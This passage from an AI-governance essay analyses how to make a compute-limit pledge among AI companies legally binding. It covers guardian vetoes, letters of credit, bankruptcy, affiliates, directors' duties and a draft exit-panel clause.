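The guardians shouldn't receive the money. In Nardo's scheme each contract carries its own reward, so with 12 claims to $5.4 billion each, a company could owe $65 billion. A commenter on the post suggested holding the money in escrow and having the guardians judge only whether the conditions had been met. Another commenter, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez, asked what would stop the company from bankrupting a guardian or settling quietly. The AI companies could address both concerns by paying the guardians'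 legal costs in advance and making private settlements invalid. Paying those costs also helps with a problem Davis raises, that each outsider may wait for another to sue first.

More guardians make it harder to buy a release, but they also make a justified release less likely. Suppose the companies have a 70% chance of buying any one guardian's consent, and each guardian has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a justified release. If the guardians decide independently and all must agree, the results are as follows.

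| Number of guardians | Chance that the companies can buy a release | Chance that a justified release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 46% |

Twelve guardians would almost always prevent a corrupt cancellation, but they would also block nearly half of the justified ones.

### Delay and changed circumstances

A single company has other ways to escape. The first is to ask a court to stop the payment. The shipping line Medafrica held up a payment this way for almost three years. Once the custodian has drawn on the letter of credit, a further order delays only the payment to the charities. The contract should therefore let a company challenge the drawing only for fraud, and charge it 12% interest, the return assumed earlier, if it obtains a delay and then loses. An English court may ignore the limit to fraud, but the interest would still remove most of the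 gain from delay.

A company could also claim that circumstances have changed too much for the pledge to bind it. Under the American rules, which O'Keefe reviews in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a duty ends if an event the parties had assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable or destroys the main purpose of the contract. Judges set a high standard. In one of O'Keefe's examples, the closure of the Suez Canal lengthens a voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles, and the shipowner still has to deliver the cargo at the agreed price. English judges are at least as strict. In 2019 the High Court held the European Medicines Agency to its London lease even though Brexit had forced it to move to Amsterdam.

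An AI company can always refrain from training, so it could not claim that keeping the pledge was impossible. It would have to argue that the pledge had lost its purpose, perhaps because an outsider had overtaken all three signatories. The contract can prevent this argument by naming the risk and stating that each company accepts it unless released through the exit procedure, since courts generally respect agreements about who bears a risk.

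### Affiliates and insolvency

The draft contract limits what "the Company" may train, so a signatory could hand its chips to a sister company and claim that it had trained nothing. Courts sometimes disregard such arrangements. In *Gilford Motor v Horne* (1933), a former managing director who had promised not to solicit his old employer's customers set up a company to do it for him, and the English Court of Appeal stopped both him and the company. But an adjudicator with 28 days to decide shouldn't have to work out a corporate structure. The parent company should sign the pledge, and the limit should cover any run for which a signatory supplies chips, money, staff or code.

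That definition would also cover ordinary customers of Google's cloud business, including rival AI developers. The contract could exempt customers that pay the market price, as long as the signatory doesn't get the finished model or share its own code.

Insolvency is harder to guard against. When an American company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most creditors from collecting. The stay may extend to cash in escrow if the company still has a claim to it. American courts usually still let a beneficiary draw on a letter of credit, because the bank pays with its own money. But a bankruptcy trustee may be able to recover collateral that the company gave the bank in the 90 days before filing to secure an older debt. Collateral for a letter of credit is safer if the company provides it when the bank issues the letter.

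Creditors could also argue that the company received nothing in return for the $5.4 billion that went to charity. The company did receive its rivals' promises to hold back, and the signatories should record the value of those promises and prove their solvency when they sign. The forbidden run must remain the trigger for forfeiture, since English and American courts resist terms that take away a company's property because it went bankrupt.

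Bankruptcy might override even a veto held by many outsiders. Davis notes that bankruptcy law can change most debt agreements that otherwise require every lender's consent to amend. A bankruptcy court might also let the company sell its chips and half-trained model to a buyer that never signed the pledge. In that case, the security should stay in place until the term ends, and the company should lose it if the sale contract doesn't bind the buyer to the limit.

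### Directors' duties and government orders

A company that breaks the pledge would lose its deposit even if its directors say their duty to shareholders required it, because that duty doesn't cancel what the company owes others. Shareholders have a stronger argument against a pledge with no exit. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to enforce a merger agreement because the directors had left themselves no way to accept a better offer. But companies sign long-term supply contracts without such an exit, and a court might treat a six-month pledge the same way.

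The directors' position also depends on the type of company. Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Directors of these companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Alphabet's directors have less room to put the public first, though they can argue that avoiding an accident protects shareholders. A shareholder vote before signing would make a later lawsuit harder to win.

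Government orders are a more tempting way out because the draft exempts training that a government orders in writing, and a company could ask a friendly official for such an order. O'Keefe lists the usual conditions for excusing a party from a contract after an outside event: the party didn't cause the event, couldn't have avoided it with reasonable effort, was unable to perform because of it, and gave notice. The AI companies should add these conditions to the exemption. An order that the company had requested would then not qualify, because the company would have caused it. A company under a valid order could train the model for the government but not sell it or use it in its own research until the pledge ended.

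### Charters, non-profit owners and locked shares

A company might build the limit into its own structure instead of signing contracts with rivals. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, and most structural promises can be undone in a similar way.

| Device | How the company could escape |
|---|---|
| A ban on racing in the charter | The board and shareholders change the charter, and a judge probably lets them even if the charter forbids it |
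| A non-profit owner that must enforce the ban | The non-profit's board decides not to |
| Automatic destruction of models or chips | The government intervenes, particularly if creditors would lose money |
| A large payment to creditors after a breach | The company renegotiates its debts |
| Wiping out the shareholders' stake | The shareholders ask a judge to stop the deliberate destruction of their property |

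Locked shares might work better. The company would issue an outsider non-voting shares amounting to 90% of its ownership, with protection against dilution. If the company raced, they would become ordinary voting shares. A judge may be more willing to allow the conversion because the outsider would already own the shares, so nobody would have to seize them. The outsider could then use its votes to stop the training run.

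The threat of losing 90% of the company would deter any breach that raised the company's value by less than about 158%, assuming a 70% chance of punishment and a 5% chance of false forfeiture. But the holder earns nothing from the lock while the company behaves, so the board can buy it off. If a breach would add $140 billion to the company's value, the board could offer the holder $50 billion to leave most of the shares locked, and the existing shareholders would keep $90 billion. The holder would also have a strong financial incentive to persuade itself that racing is justified this time.

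A trust with thousands of beneficiaries would make that bargain much harder, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of a mistake. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, a 1% chance of false forfeiture has an expected cost to existing shareholders of $12.6 billion. At the same error rate, the $5.4 billion letter of credit required an agreement worth only about $0.10 billion. Few boards would accept locked shares on that scale, and an outsider trustworthy enough to hold them might refuse to.

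### Why the pledge needs an exit

A pledge that nobody can change may become harmful. The agreed tests could turn out to measure the wrong thing, or the companies could need a stronger model to defend against attacks by someone else's model. If a careless outsider takes the lead, the pledge holds back only the developers that agreed to be careful.

Companies are also less willing to sign an agreement they cannot leave. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an outsider overtakes the three companies, and that waiting would then cost each of them $3.5 billion. Without an exit, each company's expected loss is $0.35 billion, more than the $0.30 billion that the agreement already had to be worth after accounting for antitrust risk. A reliable procedure that promptly released them in four out of five such cases would reduce the expected loss to $0.07 billion.

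The simplest way to give signatories an exit is to keep the pledge's term short. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a study of a random sample of international agreements, found that states use fixed terms more when they are less certain about the future. A six-month term already limits how long a mistaken pledge can do harm, so the grounds for leaving earlier can be narrow.

O'Keefe's main recommendation is to postpone some binding decisions until the parties know more, but to set the standards for them at the start. One way is to give each company an option to decide later whether to leave, but the company with the most idle chips would use it first. Another is a duty to renegotiate, which would make the companies talk but usually doesn't require them to agree. Such a duty also favours whichever company has gained the most bargaining power since signing. O'Keefe suggests making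 that company pay heavily if the talks fail, though the three companies would then have to agree on which of them was ahead.

The pledge would work better if outsiders decided when to release the companies from it. Large construction projects often appoint a board of three neutral experts at the start to settle disputes as they arise. English courts overturn a binding expert decision only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias or a serious departure from the parties' instructions. Those instructions have to be precise. In 1981 a New York federal court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a new contract, because there was no objective standard for judging those efforts. A clause that released the AI companies after "a material change in risk" could be hard to enforce for a similar reason.

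### An exit that outsiders must approve

The companies could combine the guardians' veto with a panel that can override it on stated grounds.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Consent | The Companies may not cancel or change this agreement, or recover any security early, unless all 12 Guardians consent or the Exit Panel permits it. |
| Panel | Before the term begins, an arbitration institution shall appoint three people who have no financial interest in any Company. Their fees do not depend on their decisions. |
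| Grounds | The Panel may act only if (a) a developer outside this agreement has exceeded the compute limit, (b) a test in Schedule 1 does not measure the danger it was meant to measure, (c) a new law imposes an equal or stricter limit, or (d) a model above the limit is necessary to stop an attack already under way. |
| Procedure | Any Company may apply. The Panel shall publish the application, hear the other Companies and the Guardians, and decide within 30 days. The limit and the security stay in place meanwhile. |
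| Remedy | The Panel shall make the smallest change that solves the problem. The change applies to all Companies from the same day, at least 14 days after the decision. |
| Earlier breaches | No release excuses a breach that happened before it took effect. |

The guardians and the panel's appointing institution should sign the contract as parties. Otherwise, the three companies might try to delete the exit clause and then cancel the pledge in the ordinary way. Letting everyone leave on the same day prevents the applicant from gaining a head start over its rivals.

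The company whose chips sit idle in the third month wouldn't qualify for release, because it is waiting for a slow evaluator and the contract already provides a substitute if the evaluator takes more than 90 days. If a developer that hadn't signed announced a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, the company could apply on the first ground. The panel could raise the limit to that level for all three signatories and keep their deposits in place.

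The panel would have trouble checking such an announcement, because an outside developer has no duty to open its data centres. The panel would have to rely on published figures, chip purchases and the model's performance, and require the applicant to show that the outsider had probably crossed the limit. A signatory could also help an outsider cross the limit to win its own release, so the panel should reject an application if the applicant gave the outsider money, chips or technical help for the run.
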